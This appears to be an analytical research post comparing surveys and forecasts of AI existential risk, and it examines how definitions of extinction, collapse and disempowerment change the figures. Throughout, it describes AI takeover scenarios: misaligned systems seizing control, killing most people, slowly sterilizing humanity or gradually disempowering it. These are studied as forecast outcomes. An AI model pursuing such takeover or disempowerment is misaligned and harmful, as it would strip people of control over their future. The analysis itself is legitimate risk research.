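The earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers, in roughly equal numbers. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasoning and tried to persuade each other. Rose Hadshar and the Institute later published the median AI forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

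| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| The same: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left): experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| The same: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Both groups thought AI was much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill nearly everyone. One argument in the teams' write-ups was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them.

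The experts' 12% includes disasters that aren't existential and excludes existential catastrophes without mass death, so it shouldn't be read as their estimate of total existential risk, with the 3% as the part that involves extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, and they might well recover. A takeover that killed nobody wouldn't count towards either figure.

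The Institute couldn't wait until 2100 to score its long-range forecasts, so it gave higher scores to people who correctly predicted what the other participants would forecast. The people who did this best were less worried about AI. The five highest-scoring AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole.

That is at most a weak reason to trust the lower forecasts. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting each other's forecasts, and they belong to a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

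### Extinction or a million years of collapse

The tournament changed few minds, so the Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why.

The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The Institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and expected them to put the risk above 10%. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Participants read background material, debated online and held video calls with members of the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project,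 compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Any of three outcomes would count:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years.
- The human population stays below one million for at least a million years.

The fall in output or population had to begin before 2100. One sceptic calculated that the output threshold meant an economic decline of more than 99%, and thought such a decline would involve the death of at least 85% of the population.

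Suppose that by 2090 AI systems run every government, army and large company. Nine billion people live comfortably on an allowance but have permanently lost any say in important decisions. The world economy is ten times as large as it is today. On Ord's definition, this could be an existential catastrophe. On the Institute's definition it isn't close to one, because the population is 9,000 times the threshold and output is around 1,000 times the threshold. That would still be true if the AI systems treated people cruelly. Even a takeover that killed 99% of people would leave 90 million alive, which is 90 times the population threshold.

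The Institute originally wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but after interviewing experts, it couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide when a dystopia had become unrecoverable or when humanity had lost its long-term potential. Its concerned advisers thought extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of what worried them.

### The forecasts to 2100

Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two groups' final forecasts did not overlap, ranging from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned and from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics.

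Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them credited the way politicians and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' arguments were not the main reason for the six changes.

One participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after thinking more about takeovers that people survive. For example, an AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, or it might keep humans alive to trade with distant aliens. They tentatively put 10% on a takeover without extinction. If the 55% and the 10% don't overlap, the Institute's definition covers 55 of 65 percentage points, or about 85% of the risk this participant described.

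The sceptics' refusal to change their minds is weaker evidence against the concerned group's arguments than it may seem. One participant pointed out in the discussion of the results that the Institute had picked these superforecasters because they disagreed. Another participant, one of the two sceptics who weren't superforecasters, replied that many hours of debate could still have exposed flaws in their thinking, but apparently hadn't.

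To check whether the definition was too strict, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. Sceptics thought mass death was about eight times as likely as extinction or permanent collapse, but the groups remained far apart, so their disagreement isn't just about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

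This check still covers only sudden deaths. One sceptic the report calls Blake wondered why an immortal AI that wanted to get rid of humanity would hurry when it could slowly sterilize people instead. Humanity could die out that way without 60% of people dying within any five-year period.

### Extinction against unhappiness

At a participant's suggestion, the Institute also asked about a longer list of outcomes by 2100. It defined "powerful AI" as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. It measured well-being by the average rating, from 0 to 10, that people in the median country give their own lives. In 2020–2022 that country was Bolivia, with a score of about 5.7.

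| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Humans deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI causes the population to fall by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being is below 4, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 2% | 4% |
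| Well-being is below 4, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |
| Powerful AI is in use and well-being is between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Powerful AI is in use and well-being is above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |
| Something else | 4% | 1% |

The groups expected different kinds of bad outcome. Adding medians is only a rough guide, but the concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction total 15.5%, about five times the 3% total for the two kinds of low well-being. The sceptics' medians total 0.06% for extinction and 6.5% for low well-being, which is about a hundred times higher. Sceptics also gave both kinds of low well-being a higher median probability than the concerned group did.

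The Institute's example of people using AI to do harm is a worldwide surveillance state, which resembles Ord's "world in chains". Unintended low well-being is the listed outcome closest to slow erosion, and it can come from misaligned AI, accidents or the combined effects of many separate changes to society. But a score below 4 at some point before 2100 could be temporary, so these outcomes aren't necessarily existential catastrophes.

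The list also misses any loss of control that people don't mind. If humans gradually lost all their influence but stayed rich and satisfied, that future would fall in the row for well-being above 8, apparently the best outcome listed. A takeover by AI systems that kept everyone happy would go in the same row. None of the outcomes specifies who is in charge, so the concerned group's 38% could include a lot of disempowerment or hardly any.

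### When AI becomes the main force in events

In the question closest to disempowerment, forecasters estimated when, if ever, AI will have "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To count as displacement, AI had to dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that they saw a less than 50% chance of displacement ever happening.

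The 405-year gap is surprising because both groups expected powerful AI this century, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. Sceptics thought many important tasks would still need people even after AI could do 95% of cognitive work. They also expected machines to take longer to master physical work, which matters for gaining control of resources. Some thought high costs or political decisions would prevent powerful AI from being widely used. Others expected humans and AI to merge gradually, a scenario the Institute's questions didn't handle well.

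The Institute added this question because some participants and early readers said they feared AI takeover most. But it didn't treat displacement as bad, and some participants didn't necessarily see it that way either. In a comment on the Institute's summary, Greenblatt asked whether displacement included cases where people follow the advice of AI systems that truly serve them, slowly turn themselves into artificial intelligences, or carefully choose AI successors. The Institute agreed that its wording allowed for good outcomes in which people defer to AI advisers and was unclear about humans merging with AI.

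Even so, the answers give some idea of how much the main question leaves out. Someone who held both of the concerned group's median views would put the chance of displacement by 2045 at 50% or more, and the chance of extinction or collapse by 2100 at 20%. That leaves at least 30 percentage points for futures in which AI displaces humans by 2045 but neither extinction nor collapse happens by 2100. Some of these futures might be wonderful and others might be permanent disempowerment, but the project didn't ask participants to distinguish between them.

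### Whether a wider definition reveals agreement

A question about the next 1,000 years covered a wider set of bad outcomes: the three kinds of extinction in the list, the loss of more than half the population, and the two kinds of low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports the sceptics' figure as a 30% chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes", without mentioning that these include a world where nobody dies early but most countries are unhappy.

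It's tempting to conclude that the two groups had agreed all along and that the strict definition of catastrophe had hidden it. But between the 2100 question and the 1,000-year question, the Institute changed both the definition and the horizon. Fortunately, it also asked about the wider set of outcomes before 2100:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
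| Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| Any of the wider set before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

With the horizon still at 2100, widening the definition reduces the ratio of the concerned group's estimate to the sceptics' from 167 to between 4 and 5. Yet the gap in percentage points grows from 20 to 27, because the concerned group's estimate rises too. The longer horizon then brings the groups within 10 points of each other. The strict definition left out a good deal of the sceptics' worry, but even on the wider definition the groups disagreed about how likely a bad outcome was before 2100.

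Most of the sceptics' extra risk comes after 2100. They gave a bad outcome a median probability of 12% between 2100 and 2200 and 20% between 2200 and 3023. The concerned group's medians were 3% and 1%, presumably because they expected the outcome to be decided this century.

There is no figure for extinction or collapse over 1,000 years, so the project can't show how the longer horizon would affect estimates under the strict definition. A survey after the 2022 tournament offers a partial answer. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. Experts gave a median of 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, while superforecasters gave 1% and 3%. The extra century reduced the ratio between the groups' medians from 6 to a little over 2, so a longer horizon can evidently bring forecasters closer together without any change of definition.

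The later agreement is also less impressive because the Institute selected participants who disagreed strongly about extinction or existential catastrophe by 2100. Groups selected for disagreement on one question will usually disagree less on another, even if the new question doesn't uncover any common ground.

The 40% and 30% figures are also rather fragile. They come from subtracting each group's median probability that none of the bad outcomes happens within 1,000 years (60% and 70%) from 100%. Adding each group's medians for the three periods instead gives 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the sceptics. The two methods give different results because medians don't have to add up. With only 11 people in each group, neither method gives strong evidence of how closely the two sides agree.

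A sceptic who fears surveillance states and a concerned participant who fears extinction could also give the same probability for the wider set. If one adds the medians in the list, low well-being makes up about 86% of the sceptics' risk before 2100, while extinction makes up about two thirds of the concerned group's. The Institute didn't publish a similar breakdown for the later centuries.

### Greenblatt's objection

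In his comments on the Institute's summary, Greenblatt objected to the definition. He said his probabilities were otherwise similar to the concerned group's, but he thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI. He estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. By default, he expected a rapidly growing economy and a group in power that would keep some humans alive.

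Several of his examples would be existential catastrophes on a potential-based count but not on the Institute's:

- AI systems violently take over and kill billions of people, but leave many survivors with a tiny fraction of all resources.
- AI systems take control of an AI company, ally themselves with a powerful country and slowly gain control of it. By the time they no longer need human allies, they have no use for mass killing.
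- AI systems receive legal rights, compete peacefully and eventually earn most of the world's wealth and power.

The peaceful examples come close to slow erosion. Greenblatt accepted that people might disagree about how bad they are, since everyone now alive could still live a full life with enough resources. He counted them because humanity would lose control of almost everything in the long run. He also thought that collective insanity and permanent totalitarian rule would probably not involve a collapsed economy or a tiny population, so the definition would miss those too.

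The Institute replied that its definition seemed to capture much of the risk for this group, pointing to the 32% chance the concerned participants gave to the death of more than 60% of humanity. That is decent evidence that they expected more deaths than Greenblatt did, but it doesn't show how much risk the definition missed, because the Institute never asked them about takeovers with few deaths. The participant who gave 55% to existential catastrophe and 10% to takeover without extinction supports the Institute's view, since the definition captures roughly 85% of the risk that person estimated, compared with about 25% for Greenblatt.

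The definition could be broader than it looks. According to one participant, the project's separate question about explosive economic growth excluded anything produced by AI systems outside human control. If the same exclusion applied to the $1 trillion threshold, a rich world run by AI could count as a collapse, because humans would control almost none of its output. But the exclusion doesn't appear in the definition of existential catastrophe, and the Institute didn't dispute Greenblatt's reading that such worlds fall outside it.

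The Institute said it would use Greenblatt's examples to write better questions about takeover. It was interested in his suggestion that AI systems are in control if they could easily kill or torture humans whenever they wanted. He thought a question would also need to exclude successors that people had chosen and would still approve of later. He regretted that the wording had to be so complicated.

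### The Institute's questions in 2026

The Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the highlights of a survey from May and June 2026, and none of them concerns disempowerment. The main catastrophe question is again whether AI will cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. In the panel's previous survey, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Institute asked about AI's overall impact on human society by 2040.

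A question about democracy comes closer to measuring a loss of human influence. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This could capture part of a slow loss of influence, since experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would strengthen surveillance and censorship. But a country ruled by a human dictator would count as authoritarian, and one with free elections might not, even if AI systems made all its decisions.

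The 2026 survey uses a method that would suit a question about disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median of these shares. For experts, the median share was 67% with rapid AI progress and about 30% with slow progress. If the panel also forecast a permanent loss of human control, the same calculation would give a remaining share for each expert.

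## Surveys that ask about extinction and disempowerment together

The Forecasting Research Institute's main question left out futures in which people survive but lose control. Several of the most quoted surveys ask about those futures and extinction in the same question. Each respondent gives one number for both, so readers can't tell how much of it was for extinction.

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

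The question didn't mention AI, so the 25% is an estimate of risk from all causes, and each respondent's figure for AI alone must be the same or lower. Most attendees were probably thinking of AI, but one wrote that full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and that most of their probability came from indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in expected timing account for only about 6% of the variation in the answers.

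### What the attendees counted as disempowerment

The organisers published some of the respondents' comments, which show that people interpreted the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. This person excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many human values, even if AI systems made all the decisions.

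The first respondent seems to count a harmless handover of power and the other two don't. People can therefore agree completely about the future and still give very different answers. Suppose two attendees both expect the following:

| What happens before 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humans go extinct | 5% |
| Humans permanently lose control, and their values are lost too | 10% |
| Humans permanently hand power to AI systems that keep human values | 20% |
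| Humans stay in charge | 65% |

An attendee who counts every permanent loss of control would answer 35%, while one who leaves out the third row would answer 15%. The 20-point difference would look like a disagreement about how dangerous the future is, but they disagree only about the meaning of a word.

The second respondent would leave out a future in which humans as they exist today are gone, as long as human preferences still mattered, but a strict extinction-only count might include it. Answers to a question about "extinction or disempowerment" should be at least as high as answers about extinction alone, but only if people use the same idea of a human in both.

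### Whether losing control is always a loss

The comments also reflect a dispute about values. Some people think permanent disempowerment is a catastrophe in itself, while others think that depends on what the AI systems do with their power.

The case for the second view is that control matters mainly because of what people can achieve with it. If AI systems reliably pursued what people would want after careful thought, the future could contain almost everything people care about even if no human made the decisions. Most individuals have little control over the world anyway, and one attendee asked how much control most of us have even over how we spend our time today.

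On the other side, another attendee expected that giving up control would probably go badly whatever alignment methods people used, and so thought extinction quite likely as well. A permanent handover is worrying because people couldn't take power back if they later found that the AI systems had misunderstood their values. Even if the handover worked well for fifty years, it would have to keep working well for the rest of history.

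People might also value governing themselves for its own sake. The subjects of a wise and generous king have lost something if they can never replace him, even if they agree with all his decisions. The attendee who imagined "us" empowering a successor species didn't say who would make that choice. Critch feared that a small minority would make it for everyone else.

The practical argument seems stronger because it can persuade someone who cares only about results. But it concerns how often a handover would go wrong, so it supports treating most permanent handovers as losses, but not all. Ord's definition fits this conclusion, since it counts a loss of control only if humanity also loses most of its potential. People who think self-government is essential to that potential will count nearly every handover as a loss, while others will count far fewer.

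### Which work they wanted to expand

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less of their resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

| Area of work | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Better futures, or improving the future that people get if they avoid catastrophe | +0.51 |
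| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on AI-enabled human takeover. The slightly negative score for misaligned AI came almost entirely from people who didn't expect AGI until after 2032. Those who expected AGI sooner leaned towards more work on misaligned AI.

The organisers asked about changes to current spending, so the highest score for a human dictator and the lowest for misaligned AI don't show that respondents considered these the most and least likely catastrophes. Suppose 1,000 people work on a danger with a 20% probability and 10 people work on one with a 5% probability. Someone could reasonably want the next ten recruits to work on the second danger while believing the first is four times as likely.

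Several respondents said they had answered in this way. One focused mainly on which problems seemed most neglected. Another wanted more work on human takeover, partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand. A third thought national security agencies would probably deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, so the community could spend less on it.

Respondents may also have understood the scale differently from one another. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, guessed that some wanted nearly every area to grow, while others assumed a fixed budget and gave some areas negative scores to offset increases elsewhere. With a fixed budget, a score of −0.14 could come from people who still wanted misaligned AI to receive the largest share.

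The funding answers don't help divide the 25% either. If a dictator used obedient AI to rule everyone else forever, most humans would be powerless but the dictator would not. Some attendees may have counted that as "human disempowerment" and others may not have, so their risk estimates might partly leave out the problem they most wanted to see more work on.

### Who was at the summit

Kulveit mainly criticised the choice of attendees. He wrote that the organisers had invited people who largely shared the views common in effective altruism and at two of its hubs, Constellation and Trajan House. He guessed that this group represents perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Prominent members of the group had written widely read memos recommending more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and the organisers had put such memos on the reading list. They then polled the attendees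 and presented the result as the view of the field's leaders. Kulveit described this process as an echo chamber.

An organiser agreed that the event selected for certain beliefs, as a meeting about existential risk would, and that some talks and popular memos had emphasized human takeover. But the organiser doubted that these had influenced people as much as Kulveit implied. The organisers recommended particular memos only at the beginning, and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks from aligned AI got many votes, while some early recommendations did less well. The organiser thought many people probably filled in the survey before reading the memos, but didn't have the full data.

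That is a reasonable answer about the memos, which mostly affect the funding scores, but it doesn't really answer the complaint about invitations. Another commenter pointed out that several other groups also worry about existential risk, including people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the groups on the commenter's list were decently represented.

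The attendees are certainly more worried than AI researchers in general, since people who think the danger is remote rarely become leaders in preventing it. But Kulveit's group leaves out some people who are even more pessimistic, such as MIRI staff, who gave a mean of 80% in Bensinger's 2021 survey. A wider sample of people who work on existential risk could have produced a median above or below 25%.

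### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed a much broader population, people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences and journals. In October 2023 it received answers from 2,778 of them, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues analysed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The general version of the risk question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two other versions changed the deadline or the cause:

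| Version in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| General, with no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

The 2022 survey, with 738 respondents, had produced the same medians for the general version (5%) and the loss-of-control version (10%).

The word "similarly" makes this question narrower than the one at the Summit. A handover that left people rich and satisfied would be permanent, but few respondents would call it as severe as extinction. Respondents still have to decide how bad a loss of control must be to qualify. One researcher might include a future in which everyone lives on a small allowance, while another might include only something close to slavery.

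The third median in the table is twice the first, but the third probability should be no higher, because humanity's inability to control AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered the different versions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. If that is enough to double the median, it would be unwise to guess what these researchers would say about extinction alone by taking some fraction of the 5%.

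Individual answers vary far more than the medians suggest. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered the general version in 2023, and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%, depending on the wording. The upper figure presumably includes people who answered exactly 10%, because the median can't be 10% if more than half of the answers are higher.

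AI Impacts also asked how good or bad it would be for humanity if machines surpassed humans at every task. Of the respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as an example. This doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment either, since respondents could have counted both as extremely bad.

### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The main risk question still combined extinction and disempowerment. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580. Answers to the general version of the question had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put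 the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less.

Neither Portfolio nor a second press account, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, reports a separate probability for extinction.

The median for the general version doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small shift can move the median from one popular answer to the next. The rise also doesn't show whether researchers had become more worried about deaths, loss of control, or both.

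In another part of the survey, AI Impacts asked how concerning various developments would be over the next 30 years. Portfolio reports that 83% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and around 70% about authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations. The figure for very powerful AI with badly chosen goals was 46%.

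More researchers were therefore seriously concerned about things that could gradually weaken people's influence than about misaligned AI, the usual cause of a sudden takeover. But these answers don't show how to divide the 10% between the two risks, because a person can be extremely concerned about fake videos without expecting them to cause an existential catastrophe, and concern about misaligned AI may reflect a small chance of something terrible.

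Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticized the framing of AI Impacts' 2023 question, and reported the view that speculative dangers distract from present ones such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. There is some evidence that framing matters. In a separate study, which Portfolio also describes, researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone can put a catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something happening now. But it suggests that few AI researchers would bring up extinction or disempowerment unprompted.

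### How the combined figures become extinction risks

People who quote these surveys often leave out disempowerment and report the answers as the risk of extinction alone. AI Impacts did this itself on a wiki page, *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, which says the median machine-learning researcher appeared to put a 5–10% chance on "extinction risk". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reported the mean answer to the 100-year version as a 14.4% risk of extinction. It then listed individual estimates as if they measured the same thing, including Christiano's 46%, which was for a ruined future and not only for extinction. It does warn that definitions of "doom" vary.

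Newer surveys also combine extinction with disempowerment. In late 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about "the end of humanity", which it defined as extinction or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, caused by advanced AI before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, while others thought it was low or impossible to estimate. A reader who saw only the phrase "the end of humanity" would naturally assume that they all meant extinction.

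*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a public event at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and the organisers had changed the question's wording, so the gap is probably weak evidence of what the public thinks. It also doesn't show whether the audience thought extinction was more likely than the researchers did or just had a broader idea of disempowerment.

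Kauk put the 2023 wording to 241 large language models in November 2026, and their median answer was 10%. When he had them choose the most likely cause, 88% of answers were loss of control over AI and 10% were competitive pressure. Competitive pressure comes closest to gradual disempowerment, because it includes companies automating human labour until people depend on AI. Kauk doesn't think the answers were independent judgments, since 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. His results are better evidence of how widely the combined figures have spread than of the risk itself. The answers about cause also don't distinguish extinction from disempowerment.

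### Ord's one in ten

A combined estimate from one person is no easier to interpret than one from a survey. Ord's one in ten for AI over the next hundred years covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including extinction, so the number alone is compatible with either a 9% or a 1% chance of extinction.

Jedlička lists *The precipice* among the conventional accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. But even if Ord's entire 10% came from sudden takeovers, we would still need his probability that a takeover kills everyone to work out his estimate of extinction risk.

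Ord's 10% also covers slightly different outcomes from the Summit question. It excludes a permanent handover to AI systems if that fulfilled humanity's potential, but an attendee who read "permanent human disempowerment" literally would include it. Conversely, Ord could count a dystopia under a human ruler, which an attendee might exclude because humans were still in power.

Forecasters who give a number similar to Ord's 10% therefore don't necessarily agree with him. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, estimated in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate covers only extinction, over a tenth of Ord's period. Somebody who shared his view would also have to answer the general AI Impacts question with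 more than 10%, even before adding the chance of later extinction or of people surviving but being disempowered.

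## How much of each estimate remains under a narrower count

Many people first learned that AI researchers put numbers on p(doom) in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a widely read post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) introduced these numbers as calculations of the risk of human extinction, but in the next sentence gave them as odds of 10%, 20% or far more for an "AI catastrophe". For some forecasters, the number is about the same as their estimate of the chance that everybody dies, but for others that estimate is a quarter of the number or less.

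### A formula for the remaining share

Converting a broad estimate into an extinction estimate takes three numbers. Let *s* be the share of the total risk that comes from slow erosion, so that 1 − *s* comes from sudden takeover. Let *a* be the chance that a catastrophe caused by slow erosion ends in extinction, and let *b* be the same chance for sudden takeover. The remaining share is:

R = s·a + (1 − s)·b

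Suppose a forecaster divides the risk evenly between the two routes, expects slow erosion to leave people alive, and gives a sudden takeover a 25% chance of ending in extinction. Then s = 0.5, a = 0 and b = 0.25:

R = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5%

If this forecaster's p(doom) is 40%, the probability of extinction is 5%.

For the collapse-based count, *a* and *b* become the chances that each route ends in extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Neither chance can be lower than before, so the remaining share can't be either.

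R is a weighted average of *a* and *b*, so it lies between them. If both routes are equally deadly, the split between slow and sudden doesn't affect R. In the example, moving 10 percentage points of the risk from sudden to slow lowers R by only 2.5 points. If slow erosion were the deadlier route, the same move would raise R.

Some estimates also include wars, misuse or other disasters that belong to neither route. Each of these needs its own term, which is its share of the total multiplied by the chance that it ends in extinction.

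Comparing the broad and narrow estimates also requires that they rest on the same assumptions. One forecasting group put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe at 38% if somebody builds AGI by 2070, and the chance of a catastrophic takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. Dividing 25 by 38 suggests that takeover makes up about two thirds of the risk, but only the 38% assumes that AGI arrives. A reader corrected for this by dividing the 25% by an 81% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives, which gave 31%. That raises takeover's share of the risk to about 82%, though the deadlines still differ, with 2070 for building AGI and 2100 for takeover.

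### The recalculated estimates

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded with Shlegeris around the middle of 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of misaligned takeover at about 35%. He put the chance that anything goes catastrophically wrong during the development of AI, including takeover, at about 50%. His 40% estimate for takeover comes from a later discussion. Vitalik Buterin gave a p(doom) of 12% and put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more.

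| Estimate | Broad total | Extinction only | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | At most 20% | At most 43% |
| Critch, deaths by about 2050 | 85% | About 85% | About 100% |
| Critch, deaths before 2040 | 85% | About 28% | 33% |
| Greenblatt, takeover only | 35% | 9% | 25% |
| Greenblatt, all catastrophes | 50% | 9–24% | 18–48% |
| Shlegeris, takeover within ten years | 35% | 9% | 25% |
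| Buterin | 12% | At least 9% | At least 75% |
| The commenter who put takeover at 24% | 31% | 15–20% | 48–65% |
| 2020 survey, assuming a catastrophe | 100% | 8–91% | 8–91% |
| The Institute's concerned group, by 2100 | 35% | 15.5% | 44% |
| The Institute's sceptics, by 2100 | 7.6% | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| 2026 Summit on Existential Security | 25% | Impossible to divide | Unknown |
| AI Impacts, survey published in 2026 | 10% | Impossible to divide | Unknown |
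| Ord | 10% | Impossible to divide | Unknown |

The remaining share for each of the last three rows could be anything from 0% to 100%. Applying Greenblatt's 25% to the Summit's median would give about 6%, but perhaps nobody at the Summit holds that view, and the 25% applies only to takeovers.

### Christiano and Critch

Christiano's total needs three terms. Takeover makes up 22 of his 46 points, and half of that involves the death of most humans within ten years. War and similar causes make up 9 points, all with mass death. The other 15 points have none within that time:

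R = 22/46 × 50% + 9/46 × 100% + 15/46 × 0% = 43%

The narrower count therefore excludes at least 57% of Christiano's total on that horizon. It probably excludes more, since most humans could die without humanity going extinct. A reader of his post guessed that fewer than 70% of these disasters would kill everyone, which would lower the remaining share to about 30%, or 14 of the 46 points. Christiano thought the chances of extinction and of most people dying were closer together than that, so the remaining share by his own estimate is probably between 30% and 43%.

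For Critch, s is 50/85, or 59%, but a and b are both 100%, so he loses nothing.

A 2040 cut-off changes this completely. He expects the slow route to kill the last humans between 2040 and 2050, so *a* falls to zero. About 28 of the 35 points for early loss of control remain, which makes b 80%:

R = 59% × 0 + 41% × 80% = 33%

The 28 points could be slightly too low, because he doesn't say when the deaths in the other 7 points would happen, and some might come before 2040.

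The cut-off would also change which policies look useful. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch says regulation that strictly prohibits fully automated AI research and development is the main thing that could reduce the risk of early loss of control. To counter industrial dehumanization, he wants a global agreement to give permanent priority to industries that serve people. Someone who counted only deaths before 2040 would see a benefit from the regulation and almost none from the agreement.

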